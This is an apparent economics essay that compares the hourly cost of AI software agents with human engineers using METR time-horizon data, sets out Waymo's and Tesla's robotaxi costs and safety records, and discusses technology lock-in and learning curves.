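| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At their cheapest points, the models' hourly rates differed by a factor of 100, although their horizons differed by a factor of only about 15. A single model's rate also varied. GPT-5 needed about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours, so a horizon 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

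Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would fall further behind METR's trend over time.

Ord was more cautious about the dollar figures for OpenAI's models. METR had apparently estimated them from the price of o1, an older model, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. That would bring o3's $350 down to about the cost of an engineer or less. It would also weaken the upward trend, since o3 and GPT-5 both had long horizons and high hourly rates. Ord had only a handful of models, and he judged the relationship by eye, without fitting a trend or plotting hourly cost against release date.

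### Bigger tasks and bigger bills

An agent can cost more to run because it does more work or because each hour's worth of work costs more. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that only the second is a reason to worry about affordability. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $4. If a newer agent does a ten-hour task for $40, it still costs only 3.3% of what the engineer would. If it does a two-hour task for $80, it costs 33%, and a few more improvements of that kind would make the agent more expensive than the engineer.

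Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts used invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt also objected that METR's curves show what would have happened if METR had stopped the agent early, not the least a model could spend on a task. An agent that leaves an essential step until its budget has nearly run out therefore looks useless at low spending, though it might have done well if its developers had set it up to work cheaply. Ord accepted this point.

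Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit where Greenblatt works, published a reply to Ord on its blog in March 2026. Redwood used METR's records of individual attempts. For each model, it took solved tasks with lengths within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon and divided the estimated cost of the tokens by the human cost of the same task. For frontier models the median ratio was roughly 3%, or $3.60 an hour if an engineer costs $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

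A further test limited what agents could spend. For tasks of a given length, Redwood estimated

P(solved and affordable) = P(solved) × P(affordable, if solved).

The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which an agent's success rate, multiplied by the share of its successes that fall within the budget, is at least 50%. If an agent solves 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes fall within the budget, the product is 56%, so two-hour tasks are within the horizon. If it solves 55% of four-hour tasks and 85% of those successes fall within the budget, the product is 47%, so four-hour tasks are beyond the horizon.

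Redwood tried spending limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost, as well as no limit. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months in every case. This is strong evidence that lavish spending did not drive the growth in METR's horizons, because a tight limit would have slowed the growth if it had.

The same test shows that costs vary between language models. The strictest limits excluded some models altogether, and the trend continued only because enough cheaper ones remained. A firm that chose the wrong model could therefore pay many times more than necessary for the same work, even though the frontier was not getting more expensive relative to human labor.

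### How a spending limit can inflate the rate

Redwood Research and Ord reached very different hourly rates from much the same data. Redwood found that the median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours.

The gap comes from how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of all lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Successes on long tasks raise the whole curve, so they lengthen the horizon even when the horizon is much shorter than those tasks.

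Suppose an agent spends $1 per hour of human work on every task it solves, and has a horizon of 1.6 hours that depends partly on a few successes on four-hour tasks. A limit of $2 per task would cover the 1.6-hour tasks, but the agent would fail the four-hour tasks and its horizon would shrink. Keeping the full horizon requires a $4 limit. Dividing $4 by 1.6 hours gives $2.50 an hour, although the agent never spent more than $1 an hour. If the longest successes were on 16-hour tasks, the same calculation would give $10 an hour.

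Similarly, once the limit passed $10, further growth in GPT-5's horizon came mostly from tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Redwood calculated that Ord's method gave rates of $5 to $59 an hour for the models it examined, 9 to 64 times the median cost of solved tasks near their horizons. Because this error varies so much between models, it could easily create or hide a trend.

Ord's rates are therefore a poor guide to what a typical task costs. They are useful to a firm that must set one budget for a mixed batch of tasks, because they show how much to allow for the hardest ones, though the firm would rarely spend the whole allowance. Even a large bill for a long task can be lower than the cost of human work. An agent that cost $50 for a four-hour task would cost about a tenth as much as the engineer.

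### Failed attempts and human checking

Redwood's 3% is the median for successful attempts, but at the 50% horizon half of all attempts fail, and the firm pays for those too. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per solved task is 6% of the human cost. When Redwood included failed attempts, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures are expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. However, a firm's bill depends on the average, which a few very expensive attempts can raise above the median.

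The tasks an agent solves may also be the cheapest ones of their length. Redwood acknowledged this and repeated the analysis at the 80% horizon, where agents solve most tasks, so the solved tasks are less likely to be an unusually cheap subset. The ratios were still well below 1, except for o1-preview and o1, which were again expensive.

The calculation omits r, the cost of review, and this omission matters more than either of these problems. For example, a two-hour task might cost $240 when an engineer does it and $7.20 per attempt when an agent does it, with the agent succeeding 50% of the time. Reviewing each attempt takes the engineer 15 minutes, which costs $30.

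| What the firm does | Average cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests find the failures and the agent tries again | $14.40 | 6% |
| The engineer reviews every attempt and the agent tries again | $74.40 | 31% |
| The engineer reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it failed | $157.20 | 66% |

If the agent were free, the last two figures would fall only to 25% and 62.5%. Redwood argues that firms can limit their spending per attempt, retry the failures they identify and still save money. That is right when failures are cheap to identify, as they often are in software with good automatic tests. The figures in the first two rows also depend on each new attempt having the same 50% chance of success, but an agent that misunderstood a task once may well misunderstand it again.

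Redwood's token costs are approximate too. METR's data don't separate the tokens an agent reads from those it writes, which cost more, so Redwood assumed an equal split. It took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice the developer's. The models also worked with different supporting software. These problems could easily change the 3%, but Redwood argues that they could hide an upward trend only if they distorted costs manyfold and the distortion kept growing in one direction.

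### Last year's abilities at this year's prices

Ord and Redwood both compared the best models at the time of their release. A firm satisfied with last year's abilities can instead switch to a cheaper model that does the same work, and so benefit from the falling price of a fixed test score described earlier. But according to *The Price of Progress*, much of the progress on difficult tests has been possible only with more expensive models.

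Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point in reply to another of Ord's arguments, that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay for the extra tokens every time they use the model. Epoch agrees that this raises costs at first but doubts that they will stay high.

Its example is FrontierMath, the hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and its later estimate was 13-fold.

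Cheaper chips are only part of the reason prices have fallen. Developers also train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, shorten the reasoning that models write out before answering, and find ways to run the same network with less computing. Epoch warned that the decline could slow, because a model below some minimum size may never make a good general agent. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to be more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

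The two curves can diverge, as in this hypothetical example. An agent starts with a two-hour horizon and a cost ratio of 3%. Each year, the longest horizon grows tenfold while the cost ratio at that horizon stays at 3%, and the cost of any task that agents can already do falls to a fifth.

| Year | Longest horizon | Cost of a task that long | Cost per hour of that work | Cost of a two-hour task |
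|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | $7.20 | $3.60 | $7.20 |
| 1 | 20 hours | $72 | $3.60 | $1.44 |
| 2 | 200 hours | $720 | $3.60 | $0.29 |

The cost of the most ambitious tasks given to agents rises a hundredfold, while the cost of having agents repeat the same two-hour task falls 25-fold.

Because the cost of a given ability falls over time, an expensive new ability would also stay unaffordable for only a limited period. If Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 were right, the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 2.9 to match an engineer's, which would take six to eight months at Epoch's rates. A model that cost ten times as much as o3 would take another 12 to 17 months. Ord's prediction of a growing lag would therefore hold only if each new generation of agents started out more expensive, relative to people, than the one before. Redwood's data show no sign of that up to early 2026.

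### Horizons since the exchange

Agents have improved a good deal since these analyses. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour on METR's earlier tasks in March 2025. At $120 an hour, 27 hours of engineering costs $3,240, and an agent with a 3% cost ratio would do the same work for about $97. But the 3% comes from models released by early 2026, and newer ones could have a different ratio.

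Hourly costs are also becoming harder to measure, because any error in the estimated horizon also affects the hourly cost. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If it spent $43 on a task at its horizon, its hourly cost would be $3.60 by the central estimate, but could range from $0.65 to $8.10 across the interval. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's earlier task set had few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long they would take a person, and that the best models had solved nearly all of the set.

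The human times are uncertain even for tasks that people did attempt. METR averages the times of those who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also accounted for people who tried and failed. This raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would reduce the hourly cost of the same agents by 22 to 32%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Redwood's 3% anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

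The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence on trends is stronger than the evidence on levels. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trends in both horizons and cost ratios could be wrong.

Work inside companies may also differ from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data and models' benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

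A shorter horizon raises the cost of automating an hour of human work, even if tokens cost the same. Suppose a firm has a 33-hour project and an agent that is reliable only on one-hour pieces. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to check each piece, the checking takes 8.25 hours and costs $990 at $120 an hour. If the agent costs 3% as much as an engineer doing the same work, its own work would cost $119.

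### When the chance of failure is constant

A simple model from early 2026 gives a reason to expect agents to become uneconomic on long tasks, however cheap their tokens are. It builds on a separate analysis by Ord, who found that agents' success rates fall with task length much as a radioactive sample decays. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every step and succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The firm then needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average for one success. If each attempt costs a per hour of human work and a person costs w per hour,

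cost ratio = (a / w) × 2^(t/h).

The cost of human work grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's cost per success grows exponentially, so the agent must eventually become more expensive. In the model's main example, an agent with a half-life of five hours takes 80 steps per hour of human work at 22 cents a step, or $17.60 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The model adds a small allowance for review and assumes that steps cost more in longer tasks because the agent has more earlier work to read.

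| Task length | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $43 | $150 | 0.28 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $597 | $1,200 | 0.50 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $3,286 | $2,400 | 1.4 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | $15,574 | $3,600 | 4.3 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 | 40 |

Without review and the rising cost of steps, the two costs are equal when

t = h × log₂(w / a).

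The break-even length in this example is about 15 hours. Doubling the half-life would raise it to 31 hours, about as much as making each step ten times cheaper, which would raise it to 32. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months also applies to the half-life, greater reliability will extend the range of affordable tasks much faster than cheaper tokens will. With a 27-hour half-life and Redwood's 3% cost ratio, the break-even length is already about 137 hours, or more than three working weeks.

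The prediction that agents become extremely expensive depends on the strong assumptions that the firm always gives the agent the whole task and starts over after a failure. A person could often finish a partly correct attempt more cheaply, and the firm could also divide the work. By the model's figures, an agent would cost about $1,125 for twelve separate two-hour tasks and $15,574 for one 24-hour task, compared with $3,600 for a person. The firm would have to pay someone to divide the project and combine the results, and some projects don't divide cleanly, but the savings should easily cover the extra cost.

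The model underestimates the cost of agents because it includes only one review per success, which assumes that the firm can recognise failed attempts for free. The 40-hour task takes 256 attempts on average, and few firms would pay an engineer to check even ten of them.

The assumption of a constant failure rate also fits the data poorly over a wide range of task lengths. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, a constant failure rate implies that it will succeed on 0.6% of tasks ten times as long. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues described earlier, the success rate on METR's longer tasks was about 34%. One likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent almost always solves some long tasks and almost never solves others. The cost per success would then be close to the price of one attempt on the tasks it can solve, and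 further attempts on the others would add cost without producing a solution.

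## Driverless taxis and two technical routes to one job

A firm can profit from a software agent that fails half the time if tests catch the failures and the agent can try again. A taxi gets only one attempt at each junction, so its software has to be very reliable before a company can remove the driver. Waymo and Tesla both now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, but their systems work differently. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, combines several kinds of sensor with detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network trained on driving data from its customers' cars.

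Waymo's service is much larger than Tesla's. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's best week, in October, came to 558,000.

### What each company pays for

A Waymo car has cameras, lidar, radar, and a stored map of lanes and signals. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. The sensors have different weaknesses. Glare, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this combination indispensable. The combination makes each car more expensive, and Waymo has to map a city before serving it and keep the map current.

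Tesla avoids both costs. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* quotes its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, promising "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras". Tesla's neural network has to infer distances that a lidar would measure, so the system depends more on training, but customers have already paid for the cars that collect the training data.

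Tesla's system grew out of software that assists a human driver. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo considers this path a "false summit". A system that can hand control back to a driver in difficult moments may perform well for years and still be far from able to drive without one.

Both companies need staff to clean, charge and repair the cars, and to help when one gets stuck. Remote staff can advise the car, or they can steer and brake it themselves. Advice may take a few seconds, while remote driving occupies one person for as long as it lasts. In a critical newsletter post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) found five Tesla crash reports in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself. Waymo and its competitor Zoox have filed more than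 2,700 reports since 2021, and none describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

### A cost per mile

Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes a full breakdown of its costs, so any comparison relies on estimates. The Chinese outlet Guandian New Media (2026) reports figures from Charles Tennant, a British car analyst, who puts the cost of a Waymo vehicle at about $180,000. Tesla's target for the Cybercab, a two-door taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, is $25,000, and the Chinese company Baidu is aiming for $78,000. The real gap could be a good deal smaller, since the Waymo figure is one analyst's estimate and the other two are targets.

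The distance a car covers each year matters as much as its price. *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 3,000 cars. If the fleet drives 3.9 million miles a week, each car would average about 1,300 miles a week, or 68,000 a year.

The calculation below uses the vehicle prices above and these assumptions, which are illustrative:

- Each car drives 65,000 miles a year and lasts five years, and the company borrows the purchase price at 8% interest.
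- A human-driven taxi costs $35,000.
- Drivers and remote staff cost $24 an hour, and a car covers 12 miles for each hour in service.
- One remote worker looks after 40 cars.
- Mapping costs $6.5 million a year in a city with 500 cars.
- Cleaning, charging and parking cost $13,000 a year per car. A taxi driver does this work as part of the job.
- Energy, tyres, repairs and insurance cost 25 cents a mile.

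If a person earns w an hour and looks after n cars that each cover v miles an hour, the labour cost per mile is

w / (n × v).

That gives $2.00 for a driver, who handles one car, and 5 cents for a remote worker with 40.

| Cost per mile | Waymo's route | Tesla's route at its target price | Taxi with a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and interest | $0.69 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| Mapping | $0.20 | $0 | $0 |
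| Driver or remote staff | $0.05 | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Cleaning, charging and parking | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Energy, tyres, repairs and insurance | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | $1.39 | $0.60 | $2.38 |

On these assumptions, both routes cost less than a driver, and Tesla's route costs less than half as much as Waymo's. The vehicle accounts for 60 cents of the 80-cent difference. If Waymo could buy cars at Baidu's target price, its total would fall to $1.00. Doubling the price of the Cybercab would raise Tesla's total only to about 70 cents.

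Staffing could make Tesla's approach more expensive than Waymo's. Their costs would be equal if Tesla needed one remote worker for every 2.4 cars and Waymo needed one for every 40. With a safety monitor in every car, Tesla's approach would cost $2.55 a mile, more than an ordinary taxi. Tesla began its service in 2025 with monitors on board and started removing them in January 2026, which cut its costs by more than any plausible saving on sensors could.

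An expensive car also has to be driven a lot, because below about 32,000 miles a year, Waymo's approach costs more than a taxi with a driver that covers the same distance. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a count of more than 1,300 cars in Tesla's fleet. Dividing the mileage from Tesla's best week by that count gives about 430 miles per car, or 22,000 a year. This is probably too low, because the count is from December and the mileage from October, and some of the cars may still carry monitors. But at 22,000 miles a year, even a $25,000 car would cost $1.18 a mile, and it would lose most of its cost advantage over a heavily used Waymo.

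The table leaves out the cost of developing the software, which is the fixed cost, F, in the break-even rule. At Waymo's second-quarter mileage, each $1 billion of annual development spending adds about $4.90 a mile. For Tesla it would add over $34, although Tesla can also recover the money by selling its driver-assistance software. Tennant estimates that a robotaxi costs $9 a mile before any driver's wages, compared with about $1 for a private car. The article gives no breakdown, but development spending on that scale could explain most of the gap between $9 and the totals above.

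Development costs per mile should fall as the services grow. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports a McKinsey forecast that the market could reach $430 billion a year by 2035. At $2 a mile, that would be 215 billion miles, and $1 billion of development would add less than half a cent per mile. Both routes need this growth, but the one with the cheaper car needs less investment to reach it.

### Comparing cars that are equally safe

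A lower cost per mile has to be weighed against any increase in injuries. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles on the same streets, so its cars had 82% fewer. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo estimated the human rate of injury crashes from police records. It raised the count to allow for the 32% of these crashes that it assumes nobody reports, and adjusted the result for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so two companies whose cars drive equally well can have very different crash rates if they serve different cities.

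An outside study supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

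Tesla has far fewer driverless miles, and accounts of the injuries in them conflict. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, one of which put someone in hospital. Tesla's report, as summarised by the Chinese site DoNews (2026), covers 3.1 million miles to 18 October and lists no injuries. Over 3.1 million miles, we would expect about two injury crashes at Waymo's rate and about ten at the human rate for Austin, Tesla's main market. Whether the true number is zero or one, Tesla's injury record looks better than that of human drivers, but it covers too few miles to distinguish it from Waymo's.

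Motorhead's main conclusion, that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than people, rests on counts that include very minor contacts. The IIHS researchers judged only 22% of the automated-driving crashes in their data likely to be reportable to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. That is between the rates for Waymo and for people, but with so few crashes the plausible range is about 0.8 to 5.8, which includes both. The monthly crash count rose from three a month in May through July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also driving more. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, adds eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months, but the crash rate is unknown without the distance driven.

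Differences in safety can offset much of the difference in hardware cost. If an injury crash costs an average of $100,000 in medical care, lost work and damage, Waymo's cars save 31 cents a mile by having 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, though some of that saving would already show up as cheaper insurance. A $25,000 car that was only as safe as a human driver would therefore lose about half of its 60-cent-a-mile advantage in vehicle cost.

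A fair cost comparison also requires equal service. Waymo's crash comparison uses human driving on surface streets, so it is little help in judging freeway safety. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix. Without freeways, some trips take longer and others are not worth offering. Tesla's service runs only from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to DoNews, and its small two-door taxi can't serve every trip that a larger car can.

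### Cheaper lidar and more similar software

The price of lidar was once a decisive argument for cameras. When Google's project began in 2009, a top-of-the-range lidar unit cost about $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut this by more than 90% by designing its own. In 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a lidar for ordinary cars at under $200. That sensor is less capable than the ones on a robotaxi, so these prices are not for equivalent products. Taken at face value, they fell about 33% a year, nearly as fast as the long-run price of computing.

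Waymo has also reduced the number of sensors on each vehicle. The fifth-generation system on its Jaguars has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to the online technical summary *Waymo*. For the sixth generation, Waymo announced 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo (2026) describes the new system as a streamlined design that lowers costs and fits several types of vehicle. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that about 300 Ojais, the new vans that carry this system, were in service by August.

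With the assumptions used earlier, four lidars add the following to the cost of a mile.

| Price of one lidar | Four lidars | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $300,000 | $1.16 |
| $7,500 | $30,000 | $0.12 |
| $200 | $800 | $0.003 |

At its original price, lidar alone would have cost more than half as much as a driver. At $7,500, it accounts for only about a fifth of the estimated cost gap between a Waymo and a Cybercab. The rest presumably comes from other equipment, modifying cars in small numbers, and comparing an estimate with a target. Tesla could still be right that cameras are enough, but leaving out lidar now saves it much less money.

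The software has also become more similar. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo once used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and gradually replaced them with fewer, larger ones. Tesla and the British company Wayve have gone further, towards systems that learn most of the driving task from data.

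The two routes still differ in design. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large model with one part that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and another that reasons more slowly about unusual scenes. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and a description of the road, which other software can check before the car acts and engineers can use to run realistic simulations. A network that goes straight from images to steering would need fewer of these components, but it would be harder to find out why it made a mistake.

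If these trends continue, training and sensors could cost both companies about the same. Their total costs could still differ, because Tesla builds its own cars in large numbers while Waymo buys vehicles from other manufacturers and adds its system to them. That difference in manufacturing has little to do with which sensors the cars use. Tesla's existing fleet also gives it a reason to stay with cameras, since data from millions of cars without lidar can't train a network to use it.

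### What cheaper computing leaves unchanged

Computing is a small part of a driverless taxi's cost. If a Waymo's computer accounted for $10,000 of the car's price, making it free would save about 4 cents a mile, less than 3% of the total cost. The computer also has to meet requirements that a data centre doesn't. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) notes that it must fit in the boot, run off the car's battery and turn sensor data into decisions within milliseconds. A firm that uses a language model can switch to a cheaper data centre the same day, but Waymo has to replace hardware in every car to switch to a cheaper computer.

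Cheaper computing can help indirectly by allowing Waymo and Tesla to train larger models, with which their cars may need less remote help and crash less often. On the assumptions above, though, going from 40 cars per remote worker to 400 saves only 4.5 cents a mile. Once the driver is gone, most of the remaining cost is for the vehicle and its upkeep, which better software does little to reduce.

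Growth also takes capital. A developer can serve ten times as many users of a language model by running more copies on shared chips. Waymo would need 27,000 more cars to have ten times as many taxis, which would cost $4.9 billion at $180,000 each or $675 million at $25,000. Payments continue while the cars are parked, at about $124 a day for a $180,000 car and $17 for a $25,000 one, so a recall or ban that keeps cars off the road costs much more with the more expensive car.

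Getting permission to operate adds delay. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) describes the final approval that Waymo needed before it could start in San Diego. According to Motorhead, Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, and Kothari notes that most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. A company without a permit still pays the full cost of its fleet but earns no income from it, whichever sensors the vehicles use.

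People disagree about how much such obstacles will slow the automation of other physical work. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a working prototype is only the start. His example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but are still not common, though the company has grown a lot. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and low profit margins held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a capable humanoid robot to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones.

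Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did for self-driving cars. If so, production could expand quickly once the software works, and forecasters could reasonably extrapolate from a steady trend of doubling output. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs tend to follow a predictable learning curve, but he is less sure about repair, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be uneconomic no matter how cheap it was to build.

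The history of driverless taxis partly supports each of them. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. By the second quarter of 2026, it was driving that distance in under three weeks. Growth sped up greatly once the software was good enough, as Cotra would expect. But carmakers already knew how to build a vehicle that lasts for hundreds of thousands of miles, and cities already had roads and repair shops. A company that wants to automate plumbing or care work has no equally mature machine to start from.

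For many jobs, the cheapest machine may be one that isn't designed to copy a person. Lee points out that in a factory, a simple fixed robot can often do 90% of a task for less than a humanoid, if someone brings it a box of parts. To compete, a robot that could fetch its own parts would have to cost less than the simple robot plus that person's time.

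## Whether early investment in GPUs and transformers keeps alternatives expensive

Tesla has already sold millions of cars with cameras, which gives it a reason to keep using them. AI developers may be in a similar position, since most run transformers on graphics processing units (GPUs) and have spent years improving that combination. A rival kind of chip or network might be expensive today because it is worse, or because nobody has spent as much improving it.

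### How a worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of how this can happen. In the model of Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from its use. Each buyer works out

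natural value + (gain per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters)

for both technologies and chooses the higher.

Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 points and technology B at 8, the other half value A at 4 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter adds 0.8 points to a technology's value. At first, buyers follow their own tastes. But once A is eight adopters ahead, its lead is worth 6.4 points, more than the 6 points by which B's supporters prefer B, so from then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing. B takes over in the same way if it gets three adopters ahead.

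The order in which buyers arrive determines which happens first. If each new buyer is equally likely to be of either kind, A captures the market 3 times in 11, even though buyers value B two points more on average. Each buyer chooses the better option available at the time.

If all buyers have the same tastes, chance does not affect which technology they adopt. Arthur (1983) explained in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that the first buyer picks the more attractive technology, which makes it still more attractive to the next, and the other technology never gets "started". According to the 1989 article, ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse the outcome.

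These results require returns that grow with adoption. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use the best dam sites first. Technologies like that tend to share a market. Arthur's model also assumes that buyers can't wait and that nobody owns either technology.

### Profiting from the end of a lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that technologies often do have owners. They accept that past choices affect present ones and that some choices look bad in hindsight. But they count a lock-in as a market failure only if people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time, and they argue that such cases are rare because someone can usually profit by preventing them.

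Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with a table from Arthur's article. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but A's value rises by 1 with every ten adopters and B's by 3, so B is better once there are more than 30 adopters. They imagine that A and B are towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner. B's landowner can attract the first firms with cheap leases and recover the money in rent from later arrivals.

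They calculate that, with 100 firms expected, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on such offers and B's owner up to 2,090. The figure for B appears to count one step of the table too many. The method used for A gives 1,750 for B, which is still enough to win. A patent owner could do the same by selling early copies at a loss.

Video recorders are a popular example of lock-in. The online explainer *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* lists VHS among inferior products that captured their markets. Liebowitz and Margolis give a different account, in which VHS and its rival Betamax were technically very similar, except that the larger VHS cassette held more tape. RCA launched a four-hour VHS recorder in the United States in 1977, two years after Sony began selling Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax there, so Sony's early lead did not keep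 out a product that buyers preferred.

The objection is weaker when no one can collect the gains. Patents expire, and whoever pays for basic research often can't charge the firms that later benefit from it. Arthur found that foresight can even make lock-in more likely, since buyers who correctly expect others to choose a technology have another reason to choose it themselves.

### The price of starting late

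Learning curves can also keep alternatives expensive. In an invented example, technology A costs $100 a unit and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of its cumulative output, while technology B costs $150 a unit and gets 30% cheaper with each doubling of its own.

| Doublings of output | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $150 |
| 1 | $80 | $105 |
| 2 | $64 | $74 |
| 3 | $51 | $51 |
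| 4 | $41 | $36 |

After four doublings each, B would be cheaper. But buyers who always choose the cheaper product never buy B, so its cost stays at $150 while A's falls to $41. B then costs 3.7 times as much as A, and anyone comparing their prices might conclude that B is the worse technology.

A patient investor could sell B at A's price and accept losses until B's cost came down. Suppose makers have produced 1,000 units of each technology at the start, and A stops getting cheaper once buyers switch to B. The size of the loss then depends on how far A's cost has fallen before the investor begins.

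| Doublings of A so far | Price to match | Units of B sold at a loss | Total loss | Units sold before the loss is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 1,200 | $24,000 | 2,900 |
| 4 | $41 | 11,500 | $273,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 | $11 | 167,000 | $1.6 million | 629,000 |

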